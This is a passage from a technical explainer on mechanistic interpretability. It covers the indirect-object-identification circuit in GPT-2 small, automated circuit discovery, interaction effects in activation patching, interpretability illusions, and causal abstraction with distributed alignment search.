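| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use the record at "went" to obtain the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", read this information from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
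| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate if the name movers are missing |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink.

Wang and colleagues found the groups by starting at the output and working backwards with path patching, using sentences with three random names as the altered input. The three name movers had the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference. On average, 59% of their attention went to the correct name. The researchers checked that these heads copy whatever they attend to by calculating what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens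 more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the scores of the names they attend to, which may keep the network from being too confident when it is wrong.

The researchers next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". An attention head computes a query at its current position, and comparing this query with a key at each earlier position determines where the head attends. The head then moves information, called a value, from those positions. Using path patching into the name movers' queries, the researchers identified the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched those connections, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

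The S-inhibition heads could be transmitting the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on other sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is the same as in the original, but it first occurs where "Mary" used to be. Outputs from such sentences changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the network tended to favour "John". Outputs with the right position but the wrong repeated name lowered it only to 1.77. Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. The S-inhibition heads work partly by signalling which position the name movers should avoid.

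Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values then led to the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the position information in those heads' outputs produced at least 88% of the drop that the same change caused in the S-inhibition heads. Replacing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8%.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in a knockout experiment that removed all three name movers at once. They expected the network to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over much of the work. Four of them behave much like name movers even in the intact network. The other four are more varied, and one normally favours "John". The researchers suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and may encourage backups, but they didn't test this explanation.

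The researchers left the feedforward layers running throughout, so the circuit does not include them, but they are still necessary. Removing the first one alone reversed the network's preference. Removing all the later ones together also reversed it, although removing any one of them had little effect.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the proposed circuit C against the full model M, using mean ablation to remove heads and the average logit difference, F, as the measure.

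**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit matches the full network's performance when every head outside the circuit is removed. The gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, was 0.46. The full network scored 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the network's performance.

**Completeness** means that the circuit leaves nothing out. Suppose a network has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one route would be perfectly faithful, but removing that route would destroy the circuit's performance and leave the full network's intact. In a complete circuit, removing any set K of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full network should leave only a small gap in performance, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

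With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers tested only a sample. The gap was small when they removed random sets or whole groups. When they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to K, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

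**Minimality** tests whether every head in the circuit is necessary. For each head, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes the circuit's score depend on that head. For example, once the other two duplicate token heads were removed, removing head 0.1 lowered the score from 1.90 to 0.60. Every head passed, meaning that its removal could change the score by at least 1% of the full network's score, but some barely did. Once the other heads in its test set were removed, removing backup head 11.9 changed the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

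Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, without the negative name movers, the backup heads and three heads with less clear attention patterns. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the larger circuit's 0.46, but random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete. Judging the circuits by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the one that omits half the heads. Neither circuit did well in the worst-case search.

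### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took many experiments and a good deal of judgement. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an algorithm, ACDC, to do the patching automatically. It represents the network as a graph whose points are components and whose edges are the connections between them. Starting at the output and working backwards, it patches one edge at a time and compares the network's predictions before and after. *SafeSeek* (2026) writes the rule for removing an edge e from the current graph G as

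D(G ‖ G without e) < τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If the change is smaller than τ, the edge goes for good. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, so the size of the result is partly the researcher's decision.

The 2023 paper reports that ACDC recovers most of the components of circuits people had found by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) goes further than that paper, saying that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits, including the one for Mary and John.

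ACDC has to run the network again for each edge, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead. A gradient describes how quickly the output measure L changes as one changes an activation slightly. If a is the clean activation and a′ the corrupted one, then

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

Researchers can estimate the effects of all components at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to sort the estimates and keep the top k. It also applies the method to a network that reconstructs images, so the approach is not limited to language models.

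The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly between a and a′. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path between the two values, as *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) explains. In this example, the gradient is 1 along a third of the path and zero elsewhere, so the average is one third. Multiplying that by the distance of 3 gives the correct drop of 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

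Other methods learn which edges to keep. Edge Pruning, for example, gives each edge an adjustable weight that ranges from removing it to keeping it, and trains all the weights together. Some methods instead trace the flow of information in a single run, without patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average results on MIB, a benchmark for comparing such methods, and that other gradient-based methods score nearly as well. Toolkits such as *CircuitKIT* (2026) now combine circuit discovery with evaluation, so running a search takes far less work than it did in 2022.

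It is harder to tell whether an automatically discovered circuit is right. Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider the circuit of Wang and colleagues the closest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model, although their own re-analysis found that the measured effects of many of its heads depend on the state of the others. Researchers therefore often score automatic methods against this circuit, even though it failed the hardest completeness test that Wang and colleagues ran.

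The circuit is also well known, so an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads and their roles, citing published work that it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

### What a circuit adds to a list of mediators

Path patching shows how heads affect each other, which a list of their separate effects wouldn't. For example, it shows that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. These connections also show the order in which information moves from the second "John" to the final word.

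ACDC produces a graph of components and edges, but the graph doesn't show what each head does, such as that head 9.9 copies names or that head 3.0 finds repetitions. Wang and colleagues had to establish such roles with further experiments, some outside the original task. For instance, on sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the network, which supports their label as previous token heads.

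A researcher who knows both the connections and the roles can predict the results of new interventions. If the S-inhibition heads transmit a position, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order should make the name movers attend to the wrong name, and it did. A researcher with only a list of effect sizes would have no reason to expect that result. But Wang and colleagues could not explain everything about the circuit, such as why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

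## When does testing components one at a time give the wrong answer?

Suppose that a component M affects a network's output, and so does a bypass B, which stands for everything that carries the input's influence around M. Both have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. In one toy network, the output is 1 if M or B is 1. In another, it is 1 only if M and B are both 1. Activation patching allows four runs:

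| Run | M | B | Output of "M or B" | Output of "M and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, M corrupted (noising) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, M restored (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the "or" network, corrupting M changes nothing, so its natural indirect effect (NIE) is 0. Restoring M in the corrupted run fully recovers the answer, so its pure indirect effect (PIE) is 1. In the "and" network, the NIE is 1 and the PIE is 0. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that M has no effect in the first network but produces the whole effect in the second, although M and B contribute equally in both.

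The difference between the two measures is the interaction effect (INT). To derive it, write Y(b, m) for the output when the bypass and the component have their clean values (1) or their corrupted values (0). Starting from the corrupted run, changing only M adds the PIE, and changing only the bypass adds the pure direct effect (PDE):

PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
PDE = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

Changing both adds the total effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). INT is the part of the total effect that the two separate changes leave unexplained:

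INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) − PIE − PDE
= Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

Adding the PIE to the last line leaves Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), which is the NIE, so NIE = PIE + INT. INT is −1 in the "or" network, because the bypass makes M unnecessary, and 1 in the "and" network, because M has no effect without the bypass.

### Two rocks and one bottle

The "or" network is a case of overdetermination, which philosophers know as a problem for counterfactual theories of causation. On these theories, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024) applies a standard example to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, and the same goes for Billy's, so by this test neither throw caused it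 to break.

In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had stood. Backup heads resemble Billy's rock, since they take over much of the name mover heads' work only when those heads are missing. Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the components already found and see whether others begin to matter. With overdetermination, testing components one at a time may not identify any to remove. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but not all of the more than 10⁴³ possible subsets.

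Mueller therefore recommends testing each component twice, by removing its activation where it is active and by inserting that activation where it is not. In the "or" network, the second test would find M. Both tests can still miss a component that needs several others before it has any effect.

Because networks deal in continuous quantities, two redundant components will usually each still make some measurable difference. Mueller concedes this, and in 2024 knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold, and redundancy can push a component's effect below it. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, one-at-a-time tests will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

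### Components that matter only to other components

Counterfactual dependence also does not always carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, but would still have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, in a circuit, A may affect B and B may affect the output even though changing A does not change the output.

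Measuring every component by its effect on the output can therefore miss how the network builds its intermediate results. Marks and colleagues found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit included a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier feature that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the logit difference, and found earlier features. Some detected particular numbers, later ones detected sequences of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing sequences.

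The search also found features for numbered citations, which were common in the test data and are probably of little use for understanding counting. Including everything that affects any intermediate step would soon make a circuit unreadable. Mueller suggests using more varied data, so that features specific to a few texts drop out.

### Every component in a transformer has a bypass

The toy networks might look contrived, but the residual stream gives every component in a transformer a bypass, because later layers read the component's output added to everything else in the stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved how large the resulting interaction can be. Let δ_M be the change in a component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in its bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output measure. Then

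|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature of Ψ between the four runs)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Curvature describes how quickly the slope of Ψ changes. If later layers simply add the contributions of M and B, as in Y = 2M + 3B, INT is zero however much the prompts differ.

When two components are multiplied together, the interaction grows relative to the NIE as corruption moves them further from their original values. Let Y = M × B. If corrupting the prompt lowers both M and B from 1 to 0.9, the NIE is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the PIE is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The interaction is the difference, 0.01, which is a tenth of the NIE. If corruption lowers both to 0, the NIE is 1 and the PIE is 0, so the interaction is as large as the NIE.

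To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by NIE and by PIE, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. One of their tasks, Greater-Than, uses sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32.

| Task | Model | What differs in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
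|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | The year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | The year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

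Patching between nearly identical prompts can miss components, because it can't reveal what stays the same in both prompts. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, none of the four induction heads would rank in the top 26 by NIE. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

### The IOI circuit re-examined

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI sentences paired with sentences containing three unrelated names. Five of the heads in the published circuit illustrate the range of results:

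| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 copies "Mary" to the output. Restoring its clean output in an otherwise corrupted run shifts the logit difference towards "Mary" by almost 2.6, but corrupting it in a clean run reduces the difference by only 0.3, because the rest of the network compensates for most of the loss. Head 9.6 has a similar function, yet its NIE is negative, so corrupting it improves the answer on average. A researcher who ranked heads by NIE alone might discard it as harmful.

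Ranking by PIE instead would recover head 9.6 but miss much of the rest of the circuit. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John". In a corrupted run neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the sentence, so steering attention can't help the network choose between them, and restoring head 8.6 alone achieves nothing. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have the same problem, because they supply the information that the S-inhibition heads use. These nine heads all rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 does by PIE, in 19th place. Conversely, four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE and between 15th and 128th by NIE.

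Within one mechanism, the PIE thus ranks heads higher if they can write the answer by themselves, while the NIE ranks heads higher if the other heads can't replace them.

### Removing more heads does less damage

Interactions also occur between the components that a researcher removes together. For two components or groups, A and B,

effect of removing both = effect of removing A + effect of removing B + cross-interaction

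If A and B can replace each other, the cross-interaction is positive, because removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In the Greater-Than task, removing GPT-2 small's feedforward layer 1 lowered the output measure by 0.374, and removing layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891.

If A acts through B, the cross-interaction is negative, because corrupting one leaves less effect for corrupting the other to add. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negative values for all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that feed into it. For heads 5.5 and 8.6 the value was −0.503. Corrupting both had an effect of about 1.79, compared with 2.30 for the sum of their separate effects.

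This arithmetic explains why corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by only 3.68, when corrupting just the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Corrupting the circuit alone had the larger effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, so a few odd cases didn't produce the result. Corrupting only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the difference by 1.44, so those heads help the network while the circuit is working. Once the circuit is corrupted, however, they push the output towards the wrong name, and corrupting them as well recovers about 1.1 of the logit difference. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

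A circuit's faithfulness score has the same ambiguity. The components outside the circuit may behave differently when the circuit is absent, so a small loss from removing them doesn't mean they are inactive.

The re-analysis also complicates the label "backup". If a head stands in for the name movers, its effect should grow when they are corrupted. Head 10.2 behaves this way, and its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 changes from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, corrupting the name movers made almost no difference to their effects. Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads with a different measure, the direct effect on the output, and replaced activations with averages, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Together they show that a negative INT is not enough to identify which component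 replaces which.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues propose reporting INT as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. A large value means that a component's measured importance depends on the state of the others. The team could match INT values to roles in this circuit because Wang and colleagues had already worked out those roles, partly by removing heads in groups. In a network whose functions are spread more evenly over its components, each value would combine the effects of many relationships and be much harder to interpret.

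### Why compiled programs are too easy a test

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. This lets researchers test a method for finding circuits on a network whose mechanism they already know, by checking whether the method recovers the program.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs from a standard collection. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

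Tracr gives each variable of the program its own directions in the network's residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can therefore arise only where one operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the prompts, for instance when it compares two counts. Otherwise the contributions add up. In most of these networks the NIE and the PIE agree, so a method can score perfectly on them and still misrank the heads of GPT-2. Mueller suggests building toy models that contain overdetermination and preemption, which would at least expose methods that can't handle them.

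### Patching can open a dormant pathway

So far the wrong answers have concerned how much a real component matters. Patching can also make an irrelevant one look important. The risk arises when researchers patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. If v is a vector of length 1, h the present activation and h′ the activation from another input, the patched activation is

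h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a minimal example. A network turns a number x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal from the input to the output.

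We now run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation from x′ = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two values, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would get if the patch had replaced the network's signal, although h₃ is still 1. The output changed because the patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected value, h₁, and added half of it to the dormant value, h₂.

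Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Feedforward layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect on the output, to look for the S-inhibition heads' position signal in that layer and in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later components can't read.

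| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in feedforward layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of feedforward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

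An effect above 100% means that the network on average prefers the wrong name. Removing the disconnected part preserves the effect in the residual stream but eliminates most of it in the feedforward layer, where patching the entire layer slightly improves the answer. Makelov and colleagues call the feedforward result an interpretability illusion. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the direction's existence depends little on what the layer learned.

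Feedforward layers have many dimensions where this can happen. The last matrix of layer 8 turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no influence on the layer's output. The same argument may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that tracing had not picked out. Makelov and colleagues approximated such weight edits in GPT-2 XL by interventions along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, almost none of the effect remained.

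### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion". They think these results reflect how networks spread information over many neurons.

Their main technical objection is that the test also rejects the correct direction. Everyone agrees that h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the signal in the toy network. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the original effect.

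This figure depends on the leftover vector being shorter than 1, whereas the patching formula assumes a length of exactly 1. When the vector is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives the full output of 5. The illusory direction's leftover also gives 5 when rescaled, because this network has a single output and only one direction in its hidden layer can affect it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2 provides better evidence, because the test gave clearly different results in two places there.

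Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. They interpret a 4.2% rate of switched answers as a failure to find anything, not as the discovery of a misleading direction. They point out that measuring a share of the logit difference can exaggerate the effect, because a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 already removes half of the difference. This is a fair warning, but the logit difference in these sentences starts at about 3.5, so removing 47% of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads normally carry a signal together, so a single component need not switch the answer on its own.

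Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues would not have accepted it as evidence of a mechanism in the first place.

The two groups nearly agree on the practical question. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and also found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching succeeded in 70% of cases. They found hardly any of it in the feedforward layer. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which everything at that position must pass through, and checking more than a direction's effect on the output. They admit that the term "illusion" presupposes some true explanation, and that the feedforward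 layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They think this unlikely, since the same argument would apply to nearly every feedforward layer between two communicating heads.

### Activations that no input produces

Dormant pathways are one example of a wider problem. Patching can create combinations of activations that no sentence would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching individual coordinates must sometimes move activations outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. Only boxes aligned with the axes avoid this problem. Grant and colleagues also found such shifts in real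 language models with three common methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but harmful if it activates something that is normally inactive. In one constructed example, a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. Natural members of class A activate the first unit or the second, and no natural input activates the third. A researcher adds the average difference between classes A and B to a member of B. The network now classifies the input as A, but entirely because of the third unit. The experiment therefore appears to confirm an account of how the network recognises A, even though it relies on a unit that the network never uses for natural inputs.

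The damage can also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a context value to the example. Normally, the network answers C only when this value is above 1. After the intervention, it still answers A at low values but switches to C above 0.75. A researcher who tested only low values would miss the change, and nobody can test every context.

They reduced the problem by training interventions to keep patched activations close to natural ones with the same intended meaning. In an artificial task, this cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without making the interventions less successful. But even a small shift can activate a hidden unit. They advise researchers to report how far an intervention moves activations and to repeat the intervention in different contexts.

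Papers may not fully state the assumptions behind their tests. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the absence of dormant parallel circuits as one assumption behind activation patching. None of the ten papers they selected had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to show how common this omission is.

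### The same circuit, different scores

Even a fixed circuit's score depends on how researchers test it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they removed whole components or single connections, what they replaced them with, at which words they did so, and whether they damaged a clean run or repaired a corrupted one. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices on published circuits, including the one for IOI, the faithfulness scores often changed considerably.

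Some of these choices change the claim being tested. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing heads, which leaves in place every connection between the remaining heads, including those outside the circuit. Removing the connections outside the circuit is a stricter test, because information can then travel only along the proposed routes. If the replacement for a removed part is an average over many sentences, the circuit doesn't have to supply what those sentences have in common, such as their grammar. Miller and colleagues conclude that the test procedure partly defines the task a circuit has to perform.

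Results also vary with the choice of sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's effect as a quantity that researchers estimate from a sample of inputs. They found that the exact effect varies widely from input to input, and that circuit discovery amplifies this variation, especially when it uses fast approximations such as edge attribution patching. Small changes to the data or settings then produce very different circuits.

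The IOI measurements are consistent with this. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across sentences is larger than the average PIE. The NIE of head 9.9 averages 0.294, and the margin of error that Vaidvanathan and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. A thousand sentences are enough to estimate that average precisely, but the average is a poor predictor of the head's effect in any one sentence. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report measures of stability routinely. For a circuit, this could mean repeating the search on different samples of sentences and reporting how often each component reappears.

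## How is a proposed algorithm tested against a network?

Researchers can find a circuit that reproduces a network's answers almost perfectly and still not know what its parts compute. To find out, they can propose a simple algorithm, specify which activations represent which of its variables, and check whether changing those activations has the effect the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests.

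### A network that adds three numbers

The Stanford AI Lab introduces the idea with a network that correctly adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. Another is that it starts with y + z. Both algorithms give the right sum for every input, so we can't tell them apart by looking at the network's answers.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of neurons, L, holds S. The test needs two inputs, for example a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 6):

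1. Run the algorithm on the source and note S, which is 4 + 5 = 9. Then run it on the base with S set to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
2. Run the network on the source and store the activations of L.
3. Run the network on the base, overwrite L with the stored activations, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the two outputs. If L holds S, the network must output 12, although the right answer is 6 for the base and 15 for the source.

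Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Inside the network it is ordinary activation patching, but the algorithm predicts the exact output in advance.

These two inputs are actually a poor choice, because if L held y + z, the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12 as well. A source of (4, 6, 9) separates the hypotheses:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
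|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| z alone | 9 | 12 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Even with the better source, the output would still be 13 if L held x and y separately and a later layer added them. To rule this out, the researcher could look for a smaller part of L that carries x alone. Swapping only that part would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

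### Intervening first or translating first

The general definition appears in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*. It uses an alignment map, τ, which says which network activations stand for which variable of the algorithm. A second map, ω, turns an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

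τ(N(x, i)) = A(τ(x), ω(i))

for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here N(x, i) stands for all the values in the network when it runs on x under i, and A stands for the values in the algorithm. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm. In the example, both routes end with S = 9 and an output of 12.

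The researcher runs the algorithm on the same input to decide which value an activation stands for. The activations of L on (4, 5, 6) therefore stand for 9. If L had exactly the same activations on (4, 7, 6), they would have to stand for both 9 and 11, and the hypothesis would fail.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any such translation combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For example, L may have different activations for 4 + 5 and 3 + 6, but both count as S = 9. Merging them is legitimate only if the difference between them never changes what the algorithm predicts. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Explaining a peck by saying that the target was crimson wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one.

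This partly answers Franklin-Hall's complaint that nobody has said how much detail an explanation needs. A description may drop any distinction that makes no difference to the results of the interventions it covers. But several descriptions can pass this test. For example, "The network outputs the sum of its inputs" is also a correct abstraction of the adder, though a less informative one.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

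Networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With N possible inputs, each variable has N² ordered pairs of base and source:

IIA = (pairs on which the two outputs agree after the swap) / N²

If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of inputs for S alone, so researchers usually test a random sample.

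A tiny example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, shows how a network can be right about every input and still fail some swaps. The network should answer "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. The hypothesis is that h₁ stands for p and h₂ for q. Take a base where only q is true and a source where only p is true. After swapping in p, the algorithm has two true values and outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95 and answers "false".

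When both inputs really are true, each hidden value also receives 0.05 from the other input, for a total of 1.05. The correct answer depends on these small contributions, which the hypothesis leaves out. Of the 32 possible swaps (16 for each variable), 6 fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network to match the algorithm after swaps as well as on ordinary inputs, and a single update raised the IIA to 100%.

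### Distributed alignment search

So far, each variable has had its own neurons. A network can also spread several variables over the same neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network for the same true-or-false task:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

This network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose only q is true in the base and both inputs are true in the source. Swapping in the source's h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network wrongly answers "false". But if we plot h₁ and h₂ as a point and rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are p and q. Swapping in the source's first new coordinate and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network answers "true". Every swap now succeeds, which shows that the proposed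 algorithm was correct and the first test failed only because it used the wrong variables inside the network.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activation vectors at that place, h_b and h_s.
3. Rotate both vectors with a matrix R, which changes the axes but preserves all lengths and angles.
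4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
6. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
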